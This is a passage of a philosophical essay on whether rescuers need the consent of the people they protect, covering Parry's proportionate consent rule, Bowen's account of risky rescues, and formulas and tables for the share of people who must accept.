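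One reply to the objection is that groups often decide how well to protect their members. A town may vote against a flood barrier, and people who wanted the barrier may later lose their homes, yet few would say the voters had no right to decide. But that vote has authority because it is about how to spend the town's money and use its land. It doesn't give the majority a general power to stop others from helping the people it outvoted. If a charity offered to build the barrier on its own land at its own expense, with no bad effects on anyone, it is much less clear that the majority could forbid it.

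Another reply is that the same objection applies if one willing passenger is enough. That passenger's answer then determines what happens to the four who refused, which might seem a worse kind of dominion because one person holds it instead of a majority. The comparison isn't very convincing in the elevator, because the four lose so much less than the fifth, whose life is at stake. It becomes more convincing as the people who don't want the rescue lose more by it. Neither a majority rule nor a rule that always sides with the willing person takes account of how much each person stands to lose.

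Allen Buchanan doubts that there is a principled way to fix the necessary level of consent, and his doubt seems justified if that level has to be a percentage. The fairness argument gave a principled defence of half, but it holds only where a yes and a no deserve equal treatment, and in the elevator case they do not. Once the answers carry different weights, the idea of consent does not supply another number. The level needed then depends on what is at stake for each side, which varies from case to case. Buchanan's doubt does not rule out a principled rule of another kind, such as one that relates the agreement needed to the harm the action would do.

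### Is one willing person enough?

Many philosophers who reject majority rule conclude that one willing person is enough. Parry calls this the Minimal Consent Requirement, on which refusal can make it wrong to defend a group only if every member refuses. He names Jeff McMahan and Helen Frowe as its leading defenders, and Cécile Fabre seems to agree, at least when the victims face their threats one after another.

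In practice this comes close to having no consent requirement, because real populations never refuse unanimously. McMahan and Frowe point out that even if every competent adult refused, any group of moderate size would include people who cannot validly refuse, such as young children. If all 8,000 adults in a town of 10,000 rejected rescue, there would still be 2,000 children, and one child is enough to prevent unanimous refusal. Frowe (2014) concludes in *Judging armed humanitarian intervention* that "we should not include consent as a separate component of justification for intervention" (quoted by Parry). McMahan similarly says that consent "has no role among the conditions of objective justification in ideal theory".

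On this view, the other principles of just war, rather than consent, determine whether an intervention is permissible. It must have a just cause, be a last resort and, above all, be proportionate. In Parry's example of the persecuted ethnic group, it makes no difference in principle whether 70%, 20% or 1% of the victims approve. The answer depends on how many people the invasion would save, how many it would kill, and whether something less violent would work. An invasion that kills far too many bystanders is wrong even if every victim asks for it, and widespread refusal cannot by itself make a proportionate invasion wrong.

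The minimal view is simple and gives the right answer in both elevator cases. A lone passenger's refusal is unanimous and so prevents the shot, but when four of five passengers refuse, the fifth is still willing and the shot may go ahead. The view combines two claims that need separate support. The first is that one willing person is enough to stop the others from having a veto. The second is that the rescuer may then justify the harm she does by the benefits to everyone, including people who refused them. Elevator 2 supports only the first claim, because saving the fifth passenger's life is enough to justify shooting a murderer, whether or not the other four lives count. Testing the second claim requires a case in which saving the willing person would not justify the harm but saving all five would. Parry agrees that majority rule should be rejected but denies that the minimal view follows.

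### Refusal as evidence

On McMahan and Frowe's position, rescuers can still consider what people tell them, because refusals can show that an action is likely to fail or to do more harm than good. Bowen calls this an epistemic role, meaning that refusals help a rescuer find out whether the action is justified without affecting whether it is.

Opposition from those at risk can be evidence against intervening for several reasons. People who live in a place usually know more about it than outsiders do, and may realise that the attackers have hostages or that reprisals will follow. Many interventions also need local cooperation, so widespread opposition is a sign that the troops will meet resistance. For this reason, the British peacekeeping manual mentioned earlier calls consent necessary for any prospect of success. Interveners may also misjudge their own case. Frowe begins from the public's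 suspicion that states claiming humanitarian motives have more selfish ones, and McMahan notes that selfish motives can distort a state's judgement of whether its war is justified. Refusal by the people the state proposes to help is a useful check on that judgement.

Even without a veto, a majority's objection can matter as evidence that a plan will fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rescuer thinks her plan has a 70% chance of working. From past cases, she believes that most residents object to 20% of the plans that would work and 60% of those that would fail. If she learns that most residents object to hers, the chance that it will work falls, by Bayes' rule, to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.18), or about 44%. If the plan would also kill bystanders, that drop could easily make it disproportionate.

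When refusals are treated as evidence, no fixed share of them is decisive. A rescuer may learn more from one refusal by an engineer who knows that the dam will burst than from 1,000 refusals by people who dislike the rescuer's flag. The pacifists in the elevator provide no evidence that the rifle will miss. A rescuer who already knew everything the residents knew, and had corrected for her own bias, would learn nothing more from their refusal and could disregard it.

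Bowen thinks this is incomplete because a population's refusal can itself make an intervention wrong, rather than only being a sign that something else does. He describes people living under a tyrant, without political freedom and at risk of severe hardship from trade sanctions, but with a good chance of surviving if they obey the law. An intervention might free them, but it might also destroy their cities, make them refugees or kill their families. Suppose it would be proportionate by the usual standards and many of them still refuse. Even if they know nothing that the interveners missed, they may be less willing to risk their lives, or may value stability more and political freedom less. Better information would not remove that disagreement, since it is about which risks are worth taking and what makes a life go well.

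This seems right about the tyranny, and it is a serious problem for the view that refusals matter only as evidence. It gives less support to requiring a fixed share to agree. Those who refuse have a strong complaint because the intervention might harm them and because their own judgement about that risk deserves respect, and neither reason depends on whether they are 45% of the population or 55%.

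### Where a fixed share still makes sense

The dominion objection is about basic interests such as life, bodily safety and freedom from slavery. Parry rejects majority rule only for these interests, and leaves open that a majority requirement could be appropriate when other kinds are under threat. A fixed share is easiest to defend when the decision concerns something the group owns or runs together, and when either side would lose about as much by being outvoted. For example, a town can reasonably vote between two shelter sites that would keep everyone equally safe. The same justification doesn't cover a vote on leaving one street outside the flood defences, because the people in that street could lose their homes while everyone else would only pay less tax.

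One protective action can raise both kinds of question. Parry suggests in a textbook chapter that a minimal standard of consent is most plausible when the abuses are extreme, the intervention poses little risk to the population, and the interveners only stop the immediate abuses. A more demanding standard fits better when the abuses are less severe, the risks greater, or the interveners mean to stay and build institutions. An outside force that can stop a massacre at little risk to the victims does not need 51% of them to approve. If it then proposes to stay for ten years and help write a constitution, it is taking part in decisions that belong to the whole community, and a vote against the proposal would be a good reason to leave.

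## Does the share needed depend on the harm to bystanders?

The rifle in the elevator case harms only the attacker, but most large-scale armed rescues also harm people who threaten nobody. In Parry's Elevator 3, the passer-by has a grenade instead of a rifle. If she throws it, she will kill the attacker and save all five passengers, but the blast will also kill a bystander. One passenger wants her to throw it, and the other four refuse because they are committed to non-violence.

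Parry thinks the passer-by may not throw the grenade, although she could have if all five had been willing. He assumes that killing one bystander as a side effect can be the lesser evil when it saves five people, but not when it saves only one. The four who were unwilling have each used the power of prudential exclusion, so the passer-by can't count their survival in favour of throwing the grenade, which leaves only one life to weigh against the bystander's.

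Parry disagrees with McMahan and Frowe here. On the minimal view, one willing passenger removes the problem of consent, and the passer-by may then count all five lives. To see the problem with this, suppose all five passengers refuse at first, so that even the minimal view forbids the grenade. The fifth passenger then changes her mind. Her own life cannot justify killing the bystander, so most of the justification has to come from the lives of the other four, who still refuse. It doesn't seem that her acceptance could give the passer-by permission to use their lives in this way. A defender of the minimal view might reply that the bystander's death is worth it because all five would in fact survive, whatever they wanted, but that reply would also justify the grenade when all five refuse.

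Bowen reaches the same verdict in a similar case. An attacker is about to paralyse five people, and a rescuer could stop him with a grenade that would also paralyse a bystander. Four of the five refuse because they don't want the bystander harmed for their sake. Bowen thinks the rescuer must then leave the fifth person unprotected, though he finds this unfortunate.

### Counting only those who accept

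Under Parry's general rule, the Proportionate Consent Requirement, defending a group is justified only if a sufficient subset of its members consent, or at least do not validly refuse. A subset is sufficient if the benefits to its members are enough to justify all the harm that defending the group will cause, with each harm given its proper moral weight.

A quicker way to apply the rule is to imagine that the people who refuse do not exist, and ask whether the rescuer could permissibly cause the same harm to innocent people to save whoever is left. With a lone pacifist in the elevator, nobody is left, so there is no reason to shoot. With five passengers and a rifle, one is left, and saving one life justifies shooting a murderer. One is also left in the grenade case, but saving one life does not justify killing a bystander.

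The test removes only the benefits to the people who refuse. They are still in the elevator, and a rescue could wrong them in other ways. Bowen considers the test incomplete because these people keep their rights against being put at risk.

Parry treats each passenger exactly as he treated the lone passenger and then adds up the results. Unlike a vote, the rule never turns the passengers' answers into a group decision. Treating them individually lets him answer Allen Buchanan, who argued that a consent requirement based on an objection to paternalism would implausibly require everyone to consent. Parry replies that a rescuer is not being paternalistic towards the others if she can justify her action by the good of the willing passenger alone.

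### How many people must accept?

Suppose *n* people will die without a rescue that would save them all but kill *b* bystanders. If killing one bystander is justified only by saving at least *k* people, then at least *k* × *b* of the *n* people must accept the rescue, a share of *kb*/*n*. Even when no bystander is in danger, at least one person must accept, because harming the attacker also needs a justification.

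Parry uses a ratio of five people saved for each bystander killed, which he bases on common judgements about the runaway trolley. He says the figure is only for illustration and that readers may substitute their own. With that ratio, the rule gives the following results.

| People at risk | Bystanders killed | Must accept | Share of the group | Refusals that would still allow the rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
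| 5 | 1 | 5 | 100% | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 50% | 5 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 5% | 95 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.5% | 995 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 50% | 50 |

In the first four rows, the number of people who must accept stays at five, while the share falls from everyone to one person in 200. The share itself makes no difference. Parry makes this point by saying that the number of people who refuse matters, but that is accurate only for a group of a given size. If 95 people refuse, a group of 100 still has the five it needs, but a group of 99 has only four.

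For a fixed harm, then, the share who must accept is smaller in a larger population. If four people in a group of five accept (80%), the rescuer must let them die, but if five in a group of 1,000 accept (0.5%), she may go ahead. This looks more reasonable if one thinks of acceptances as lives that the rescuer may count, because the large group has five such lives and the small one has only four. It would look perverse if one thought of acceptances as votes.

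However, real harms often grow with the population. Invading a large country usually kills more bystanders than invading a small one. Under the five-to-one ratio, the share needed is five times the number of bystanders killed per person at risk, so it stays the same if the harm grows in proportion to the group. If an intervention kills one bystander for every 20 people at risk, 25% of those at risk must accept it, whatever the size of the group. If it kills one for every five, everyone must accept it, and if it kills more than that, even unanimous acceptance is not enough. The share shrinks as the group grows only for actions that do about the same harm however many people they protect, such as destroying a single missile battery.

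Parry says that in his example of the persecuted ethnic group, approval by 70%, 20% or 1% of the victims could be enough, depending on the size of the group, the number of refusals and the harm to innocent people. Suppose the group has 100,000 members, all of whom will die without an invasion. Under the five-to-one ratio, 70% approval would be enough if the invasion killed no more than 14,000 bystanders. With 20% approval the limit would be 4,000, and with 1% it would be 200. This meets Buchanan's demand for a principled way to decide how widespread consent must be, though it does not give a single percentage.

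The table counts only people who accept, but the weaker wording of the requirement also counts people who stay silent. In the earlier example of 1,000 people at risk, 50 accepted and 920 stayed silent. If protecting them would kill 20 bystanders, the rule requires 100 people, so the action is wrong under an opt-in standard, with 50, but passes easily under an opt-out standard, with 970.

The simple count also assumes that everyone has the same amount to gain. In his 2025 textbook chapter, Parry says the calculation must include how much each person would benefit as well as how many would. Preventing a broken leg counts for less than saving a life. Philosophers disagree about whether small benefits to very many people can together ever justify killing someone, and the consent requirement does not settle that question. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the table's tiny percentages to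 an action that protects a million people from a minor loss.

Bystanders' consent matters too. In one of the chapter's examples, five kidnap victims all want a rescuer to throw a grenade that would put a bystander, Billy, at risk, and Billy is willing to accept the risk for their sake. Parry thinks the risk to Billy should then count for less against the rescue. Bowen makes a similar point about a trolley that threatens five people. He supposes that saving them would justify diverting it onto one person but not onto two. If two people are on the side-track and one consents to die, diverting the trolley becomes permissible because it overrides only one person's right.

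Suppose four of the ten bystanders in the last row of the table accepted the danger. If their deaths counted for nothing, the number of beneficiaries who must accept would fall from 50 to 30. The number would be slightly higher than 30 on Bowen's view, because he thinks there is still some reason not to harm a person who has consented.

Refusals can weaken the case for an action even when they are too few to rule it out. Parry uses this idea to interpret the slogan "Not in My Name" from the British protests against the 2003 invasion of Iraq. One of the government's arguments was that the war would help protect people in Britain from terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Parry suggests that the protesters were not only expressing disapproval but also refusing their own share of this supposed benefit, which made the war harder to justify even if the government ignored them. The interpretation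 is attractive, but many protesters presumably thought that the war would not make them safer, and it is not clear that someone who denies there is any benefit has refused one.

### One refusal and four deaths

Elevator 3* reverses the numbers. Four passengers want the passer-by to throw the grenade and only one, Rafi, refuses. If she cannot count Rafi's life, the grenade would save four people but kill one bystander, which falls short of the five-to-one ratio. She must then not throw it, and all five passengers die.

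This result depends on exact numbers. Rafi's refusal would change nothing if saving four people were enough to justify killing one, or if there were a sixth passenger who was willing. (Elevator 3 is less sensitive to the numbers, since any required ratio above one to one rules out the grenade there.) But larger groups can produce a similar result without one person's choice mattering so much. With 100 people at risk and ten bystanders in danger, if 51 people refused, the 49 who want rescue would be left to die.

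Many people will feel that Rafi ought to agree. Parry considers a similar objection. People have a duty to perform easy rescues, it says, and Rafi can save four lives merely by accepting his own rescue, so it would be wrong for him to refuse. The objection then adapts David Estlund's idea of normative consent, which holds that if someone wrongly withholds consent, the moral situation can be the same as if they had given it. Rafi's refusal would then be void, and the passer-by could count his life and throw the grenade.

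The objection is serious for Parry because it relies only on what individuals owe one another, without claiming that groups have any special moral importance. Victor Tadros similarly argues that victims of crime may have a duty to authorise the punishment of offenders to protect future victims. Taken far enough, the objection would bring back the minimal view, since one willing passenger would put all the others under a duty to accept.

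Parry rejects two quick replies. The first is that no one has to use what is theirs to help other people, which he finds too extreme. A man who can easily pull four non-swimmers out of a shallow pond may have a duty to do so, and if he refuses, others may use his body to save them without wronging him. The second reply is that contributing to a killing would be a terrible burden on a pacifist's conscience. Parry sees a difficulty in letting conscience release people from a duty to protect others from murder.

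He replies that Rafi has no moral reason to accept, because nobody has a moral reason to create a lesser-evil justification for harming an innocent person.

### Barry on the trolley track

To support this, Parry describes an attacker who has sent a trolley towards four people tied to a track. A rescuer could divert it onto a side-track, where it would kill a bystander. Further down the main track, Barry is crossing. The rescuer may divert the trolley if Barry stays where he is, because it then threatens five people, but not if he steps off and it threatens only four. Parry thinks Barry has no reason to stay. He says it would be absurd to think that Barry had a reason to step back onto the track if he had already crossed.

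Parry argues that the danger to Barry could explain why he has no duty to stay, but not why staying would be bizarre even if he were happy to take the risk. Another possible explanation is that people who deliberately put themselves in danger have a weaker claim to rescue, in which case Barry would not count as a full fifth life.

Parry removes that possibility in a second version, where a man called Jimmy is asleep on a nearby bench and Barry can place him on the track without waking him. Jimmy would not have chosen to be on the track, so his claim to rescue would be as strong as anyone's, and the rescuer would have her justification. Parry still thinks Barry has no reason to move him, so moving him would be senseless as well as wrong. In contrast, when someone wrongly uses another person to achieve something good, we can usually understand why.

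Parry explains these cases as double counting. The four people's need for rescue has already been weighed against the bystander's claim not to be killed, and it was not enough. Anyone who then treats their need as a reason for Rafi to add his own life to their side counts it twice and gets around the protection the bystander's right is supposed to provide. If anything, Parry says, the bystander's claim gives Rafi a reason to refuse. By contrast, Barry would have a good reason to push the bystander off the side-track to safety, because the rescuer could then save the four without killing anyone.

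The trolley cases give this reply less support than they seem to. When Barry puts Jimmy on the track, he creates a new danger, and rescuing Jimmy only undoes it. Overall, four people survive who would otherwise have died and one bystander dies, which is the exchange the rescuer could not justify in the first place. Rafi is already in danger, so if he accepts rescue, five people survive who would otherwise have died, and the ratio allows one bystander's death for that. Barry would be creating a benefit so that the rescuer could appeal to it, whereas the benefit of saving Rafi was available anyway. A trolley case without this difference would need a fifth person who is already tied to the track and refuses rescue, but that would be Elevator 3* in a different setting and could not provide independent support.

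The double-counting argument therefore has to succeed on its own. It shows that Rafi's position is unlike that of the man at the pond, who can help four people without anyone being killed. But it assumes that if the four passengers' need cannot justify the passer-by in killing the bystander, that need cannot give Rafi any reason to accept. These are separate questions. Saving four people is not enough to justify the killing because there is a strict constraint on killing, not because four lives matter less than one. Rafi is deciding whether to let his own survival count, not whether to kill anyone, and he could reasonably treat the lives of the four people beside him as some reason to let it count. Parry's claim that he has no reason seems too strong.

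A weaker claim would be enough for Parry's purposes, though. The objection works only if Rafi has a duty that lets others proceed as if he had fulfilled it. A duty to help make an innocent person's death permissible is much harder to believe in than a duty to wade into a pond. The bystander would also have a strong complaint about being killed on the basis of an agreement Rafi never gave.

The step from "wrong" to "void" is also doubtful, because a choice can be wrong and still take effect. In discussing people who refuse for selfish reasons, Bowen gives the example of a man who promises his partner that he will not consent to anyone else touching him, and then consents anyway. The man wrongs his partner, but his consent still releases the other person from the duty not to touch him. The example does not prove that every wrongful refusal takes effect, and Parry's own remarks about the pond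 suggest that some do not. He also allows that a refusal might be invalid if, for example, a passenger refused purely out of racist hatred for the others. He claims only that a refusal is not void simply because it would leave other people undefended.

### Is the rule too strict and too permissive?

In a 2025 chapter, Parry lists Bowen's article and David Clark's *Refusing Protection* (2023) as developments and criticisms of the general approach. Parry also says critics may complain that the rule inherits the odd results of both the majority and the minimal views. When the benefits are far greater than the harm, the rule permits protection that almost everyone refuses, as the minimal view does. When benefit and harm are finely balanced, it allows some members of a group to prevent the rescue of others, which was the main complaint against majority rule. Parry says the rule's defenders accept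 that it can be very demanding or very undemanding, depending on the circumstances.

The charge that Parry's rule is too strict is a form of the dominion objection, which Bowen says applies to it as well as to majority rule. But the people who refuse have much less power under Parry's rule. Majority rule would let the four pacifists forbid even the rifle, while Parry's rule only lets them stop their own lives from counting towards the justification for harming someone else. If Rafi had taken the stairs, the other four passengers would have been too few to justify the grenade. His refusal leaves them no worse off than if he had never been there, so it is hard to say that he has taken away something they were entitled to.

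The charge that the rule is too permissive is harder to answer. If five people in a group of 1,000 accept and 995 refuse, the rule gives the same result as if the 995 were absent, and a million more refusals would not change it. Yet Parry allows that a very large number of refusals might make it wrong to rescue one willing person. The rule is consistent with this only if being rescued against one's will counts as a harm in itself. Parry's wording would permit that, since it covers all the harm that the defence causes.

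Giving unwanted rescue even a small weight would considerably raise the share needed. Suppose, for illustration, that each unwanted rescue counted as one-thousandth of a bystander's death. In the group of 1,000, the number who must accept would rise from five to ten. In a group of a million it would rise to nearly 5,000, so the share needed would level off at about 0.5% instead of falling towards zero. But refusals could again stop a rescue that harms no bystander. At this weight, the passer-by could not save one willing passenger, even with the rifle, if more than 200 others refused. Anyone who finds that unacceptable would have to give unwanted rescue no weight, or a smaller weight, which would let more people refuse before the same problem returned.

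## What if the protective action endangers the people it protects?

One-thousandth of a death was an arbitrary value for the harm of an unwanted rescue. When the rescue also physically endangers the people it is meant to save, there is a real harm to measure, and it can be large. Rescuing the pacifists in the elevator would have violated their principles without putting their lives at risk. But people living under a murderous government may refuse an invasion because the invaders' bombs could kill them, and a frail patient may refuse evacuation before a flood because the journey could be fatal.

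### What a refusal does when the rescue is dangerous

On Bowen's account, if someone refuses a rescue that would endanger them, the rescuer can no longer count the benefit to that person, and their right not to be endangered still counts against the rescue. If they accept, the rescuer can count the benefit, and the right no longer counts against the rescue. Parry built his rule around whether the benefit counts, because his 2017 paper deliberately sets aside danger to the beneficiaries.

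In Not-So-Risky Other-Defense, an attacker is about to paralyse five people from the waist down. A rescuer can stop him only by killing him, which carries a trivial chance of death for each of the five, and three of them competently refuse because of that chance. Bowen thinks she may still kill the attacker, because saving the two who accept is reason enough to do so and their claim to be saved outweighs the other three people's right not to face a trivial risk. He compares the three to bystanders whom the attacker is not threatening, and thinks the rescuer could expose bystanders to so small a risk to save two people from paralysis.

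In Group Risky Other-Defense, the attacker has a 99% chance of paralysing all five unless the rescuer shoots him, but the shot carries a 10% chance of death for the victims. Again, three of the five refuse. Bowen assumes that paralysis is worse than a 10% chance of death, so the rescuer could shoot if all five were unconscious and she had no evidence that any of them would object. Bowen also assumes that it is wrong to impose a 10% risk of death on three unwilling people to save two others from paralysis. It follows that she may not shoot, and all five will almost certainly be paralysed.

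The conclusion depends mostly on the second assumption, which Bowen doesn't argue for. He tells readers who disagree to imagine a higher risk. The two cases therefore show what the limit depends on, but not where it lies. Majority rule forbids both rescues, since three of five people refuse each time, and the minimal view permits both, since two are willing each time. Parry's test, in which the rescuer imagines that the people who refuse do not exist, also permits both, because it leaves two willing victims, a liable attacker and nobody else in danger. On Bowen's account, the rescuer should instead imagine that the people who refuse are bystanders.

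This also gives him a better answer to the dominion objection than he had in the grenade case. The three who refuse in Group Risky Other-Defense prevent the rescue of the other two only by insisting that nobody expose them to a one-in-ten risk of death for other people's benefit. Any stranger could insist on the same thing, and nobody would call that dominion over the two who want rescue.

A risk that is trivial for three people may not be trivial for a population. Suppose the chance of death in the first case is one in 10,000 and a million people refuse. The rescuer should then expect about 100 of them to die so that two people can avoid paralysis, which is too many. Parry suspected that a very large number of refusals might make it wrong to rescue one willing person. If the rescue carries even a slight danger, Parry is right, and the conclusion no longer depends on treating unwanted rescue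 as a harm in itself.

### When people accept the danger

In his textbook chapter, Parry calls the discounting of refused benefits the "negative" thesis. He pairs it with a "positive" one, which discounts a risk when the person facing it accepts it, as the bystander Billy did with the grenade. The size of the discount is a separate question. Bowen suggests that, with a man's permission, one may break both his arms to save somebody else from one broken arm. Without his permission, the benefit would have to be much greater than the harm. Consent therefore considerably lowers the benefit needed to justify a harm, but the harm still counts.

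A protector needs answers from both the people she would protect and the people she would harm. If a dam operator can save a town only by releasing water onto farms downstream, the townspeople's answers determine which benefits she may count, and the farmers' answers affect how heavily the damage counts against her.

Medical researchers face a similar question when a study endangers people who never joined it. For example, researchers in some trials deliberately infect volunteers with a disease that could spread to their neighbours. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* explains that US regulations set no specific limit on the risks to people outside a study and do not require their consent. Holly Fernandez Lynch finds this hard to reconcile with the apparent moral equality of participants and bystanders, and one remedy would be to give bystanders the same protections as participants.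 Walen (2020), in *Using, risking, and consent*, defends treating them differently because research uses participants as a means to its results, but puts bystanders at risk without using them. Frowe (2019), in *Bystanders, Risks, and Consent*, thinks the permissible risk to bystanders depends on how much good the trial might do, and criticises proposals for a very low ceiling that ignores this.

By Walen's distinction, the three people who refuse in Bowen's cases are like bystanders, because killing the attacker saves the two willing victims without using the other three. Some protection, however, works through the people who refuse it. Suppose a town could protect newborn babies by adding a vaccine to its water that stopped unwilling adults from passing on a disease. The town would be using those adults' bodies to protect the babies, so the adults' refusal should weigh more heavily than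 a stranger's objection to a side effect.

### Who should bear the danger?

Even when enough people accept a rescue, the rescuers may have to choose who bears its risks. Jeff McMahan argues that soldiers may fight in ways that are safer for themselves and more dangerous for civilians, as long as the civilians can still expect to benefit. Bowen illustrates this with a woman who is drifting down a river towards a waterfall. A passer-by can pull her out in a way that either breaks her arm or dislocates his own shoulder. He may choose to break her arm, since she would otherwise have died and so seems to have no complaint. But he may not leave her paralysed to spare himself a broken finger, because a person has a duty to accept an injury that small to save someone from paralysis.

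The same reasoning applies to a larger case. A regime has taken 100 hostages and intends to kill 50 of them. The rescuing army has two plans for storming the building. Under the first, five hostages will probably die but no soldiers will. Under the second, all the hostages will survive but five soldiers will probably die. The first plan raises each hostage's chance of survival from 50% to 95%, so on McMahan's principle the army may choose it.

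Bowen accepts this for hostages who want to be rescued. But a hostage who has refused rescue has a complaint about the extra danger, because she would prefer that the army had not come. Telling her that she is better off than if it had stayed away does not answer that complaint. He concludes that imposing risk on people who refuse is harder to justify than imposing it on people who accept, and no easier to justify than imposing it on bystanders.

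Kai Draper has defended the opposite view on the second point, arguing that a person who refuses protection at least receives some benefit in return for the danger, while a bystander receives nothing. Bowen replies that this confuses a duty not to harm people with a duty to compensate them afterwards. Someone who smashes a neighbour's window and pays for it has still breached his duty not to smash it. The person has also refused to let others use the benefit as a justification.

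Bowen's example is a bombing campaign in a just war of intervention. The enemy government is persecuting civilians, 80% of whom welcome the war and live mostly in the cities. The other 20% reject it and live mostly in the mountains. Pilots who fly high avoid anti-aircraft fire, but their bombs are less accurate and kill more civilians. Bowen would let them fly higher over the cities than over the mountains, where they must fly as low as they would over a neutral country with nothing to gain from the war. Pilots can't fly lower for only the few city-dwellers who reject the war, so he justifies the extra danger to them as the lesser evil. The earlier advice to look for divisible protection therefore applies to risks too. Even if everybody must receive the protection, the protector may be able to keep some of its risks away from people who refused it.

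Treating people who refuse rescue exactly like bystanders has a counterintuitive result. Suppose the danger must fall either on a hostage who refused rescue or on a shopkeeper across the street. The hostage will probably gain from the rescue, while the shopkeeper can only be made worse off. On Bowen's view, this is no reason to spare the shopkeeper, because that would mean giving the hostage more danger on the grounds that the rescue benefits her, and her refusal is supposed to rule out that argument. Many people would spare the shopkeeper anyway. They could hold that a refusal stops a rescuer from using the benefit to justify the rescue, but still lets the rescuer consider it when choosing which of two people to endanger.

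People who expect the rescue to happen anyway could also refuse just to get the safer treatment. Bowen agrees that this would be wrong but would still count their refusals. He compares them to voters, who many people think may choose a candidate for any reason. He is not very worried about such refusals, but they are a bigger problem if they also help determine whether the rescue may happen.

### A threshold for dangerous protection

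Bowen gives no formula. The one below is not his, and only illustrates what his account could imply for a population in which everyone answers. It uses six quantities:

- *N* is the number of people at risk.
- *s* is the share of them who accept the protective action.
- *b* is the net expected benefit to each person who accepts, after subtracting the danger that the action poses to them.
- *c* is the expected harm that the action does to each person who refuses.
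- *H* is the total harm to bystanders.
- *k* is the extra weight of harm that the protector causes, compared with harm that she prevents.

The benefits that count are those to the people who accept, which come to *sNb*. The harms that count against the action fall on the people who refuse and on bystanders, and with their extra weight they come to *k*[(1 − *s*)*Nc* + *H*]. The action is proportionate if the benefits are at least as large as the harms. Rearranging that condition gives the share who must accept:

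*s* ≥ (*kc* + *kH*/*N*) / (*b* + *kc*)

If the action endangers no bystanders, *H* is zero and the required share doesn't depend on the size of the population. The table gives this share for three values of *k*. The middle value is the same five-to-one ratio that Parry used for bystanders.

| Harm to each refuser, as a share of the benefit to each accepter | *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
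| 1% | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| 10% | 9% | 33% | 50% |
| 20% | 17% | 50% | 67% |
| 50% | 33% | 71% | 83% |

These shares are the same for 100 people and for 100 million, so a protector, human or AI, could not dismiss refusals just because the population is large. Unlike a fixed harm to bystanders, the danger to people who refuse grows with their number, so it doesn't become less important in a larger group. This is one reason a substantial share might have to agree even among millions.

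Suppose 1,000 people will certainly die without a rescue, the rescue gives each of them a 10% chance of death, and it will kill 20 bystanders. Measured in lives, *b* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.1, so with *k* at 5, about 43% of the 1,000 must accept. For a population of a million with the same 20 bystanders, the threshold falls only to about 36%. Parry's rule, counting only bystanders, would require 10% in the first case and 0.01% in the second. If half the bystanders accepted the danger and their deaths were not counted, the threshold in the first case would fall from 43% to 39%.

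The formula also reproduces Bowen's two verdicts under plausible assumptions. If paralysis is half as bad as death, 56% must accept the 10% risk in Group Risky Other-Defense, so two people out of five are too few. If the trivial risk in the other case is one in 10,000, the required share is about 0.1%, so one willing person is enough.

A simple majority is the right threshold when *kc* equals *b*, meaning that the weighted harm to each person who refuses equals the benefit to each person who accepts. In that case a yes and a no deserve equal treatment, as the fairness argument for majority rule held. Even a small change in the danger moves the threshold away from 50%. If a protector finds a safer method that reduces *c* from 20% of *b* to 1%, the share of the group that must accept falls from 50% to 5%. Finding a safer method may be easier than changing people's minds, and it is better for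 those who still refuse.

People who want a rescue but refuse it to get safer treatment can now do more damage. Suppose 90% of a population want a rescue that requires 36% to accept. If two-thirds of them refuse in the hope of a lower risk, only 30% will have accepted, and the rescue will be wrong even though nearly everyone wanted it.

It is also unclear whose estimate of the danger the formula should use. If the protector sets *c* by her own judgement, she overrides the disagreement about risks and values that made refusals matter in Bowen's tyranny example. If the people who refuse set it, any of them can raise the threshold by exaggerating. Evidence can settle how likely a death is, but the required share may depend on how much worse someone considers exile than dictatorship, which evidence can't settle.

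### Do small harms and benefits add up?

The formula adds up benefits and harms however small they are, which can give absurd results. Suppose an action would kill one bystander and spare each of ten million people a mild headache, with each headache valued at one-millionth of a life. If *k* is 5 and the action poses no danger to anyone who refuses, it would be proportionate under the formula if five million of them accepted.

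A reason to reject this comes from McMahan, in *Defence Against Parfit’s Torturers*. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined 1,000 "Harmless Torturers", each of whom presses a button that gives a tiny electric shock to each of the same 1,000 victims. No single torturer makes much difference to anybody, but together they cause every victim eight hours of agony. McMahan compares them with 1,000 "Inflictors", who give equally tiny shocks but have no victims in common. A million people then feel one barely perceptible pain each. (In Parfit's original the single shocks are imperceptible, but McMahan makes them just strong enough to feel.)

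Each Inflictor causes as much total pain as each Harmless Torturer, but her act seems much less wrong. It would still seem less wrong if she had 5,000 victims and caused five times as much pain. McMahan thinks it would be disproportionate to stop her by making her feel, all at once, even 100 of the 1,000 tiny pains she inflicts. He concludes that an act's total harm matters little unless the act causes or contributes to a significant harm to particular people.

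McMahan is writing about how much force an attacker is liable to, so applying his conclusion to people who accept or refuse protection takes an extra step. He thinks it would be wrong to kill one Harmless Torturer if the other 999 will still press their buttons, because killing him would spare each of the 1,000 victims only a tiny part of their pain. If so many tiny benefits can't justify killing a culpable attacker, they can hardly justify killing an innocent bystander, and millions of avoided headaches are not obviously different. For harms, he uses the same test to judge both how wrong an act is and how much force the attacker is liable to, so a trivial inconvenience to each of a million people who refuse protection should not add up to a reason to let someone die.

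Small risks of death should still count. A one-in-10,000 chance of death is a small expected harm to each person, but across a million people it probably means about 100 deaths, each as serious as a harm can be. The Inflictors' shocks, by contrast, are never serious for anyone. The formula is therefore more reliable when *c* represents a small chance of grave harm than when it represents a certain annoyance, even if the value of *c* is the same.

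Small harms also matter more when they fall on people who are already suffering. In another of the paper's cases, a "Single Torturer" adds one tiny pain to the 999 equally tiny insect bites that each of his victims is about to suffer. McMahan thinks he acts just as wrongly as a Harmless Torturer, although the rest of the pain comes from nature. A protective measure that cuts everyone's water supply by 5% may be a nuisance in most households but a serious harm in one already short of water, and an average value of *c* would hide this difference.

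The problem is harder when a protector can choose how much force to use. If a defender must kill either all 1,000 Harmless Torturers or none, McMahan thinks she may kill them all, since 1,000 innocent people would otherwise suffer agony. But if she can kill any number, each extra death reduces each victim's pain only slightly. No single killing then seems worth it, but McMahan denies that she should therefore kill nobody. He suggests that killing ten, and perhaps 20, would be too few to do any real good, while killing 950 would be too many, because the last deaths would prevent only mild pain. He thinks any number between these two ranges is permissible, though he doesn't claim to know exactly where the ranges end.

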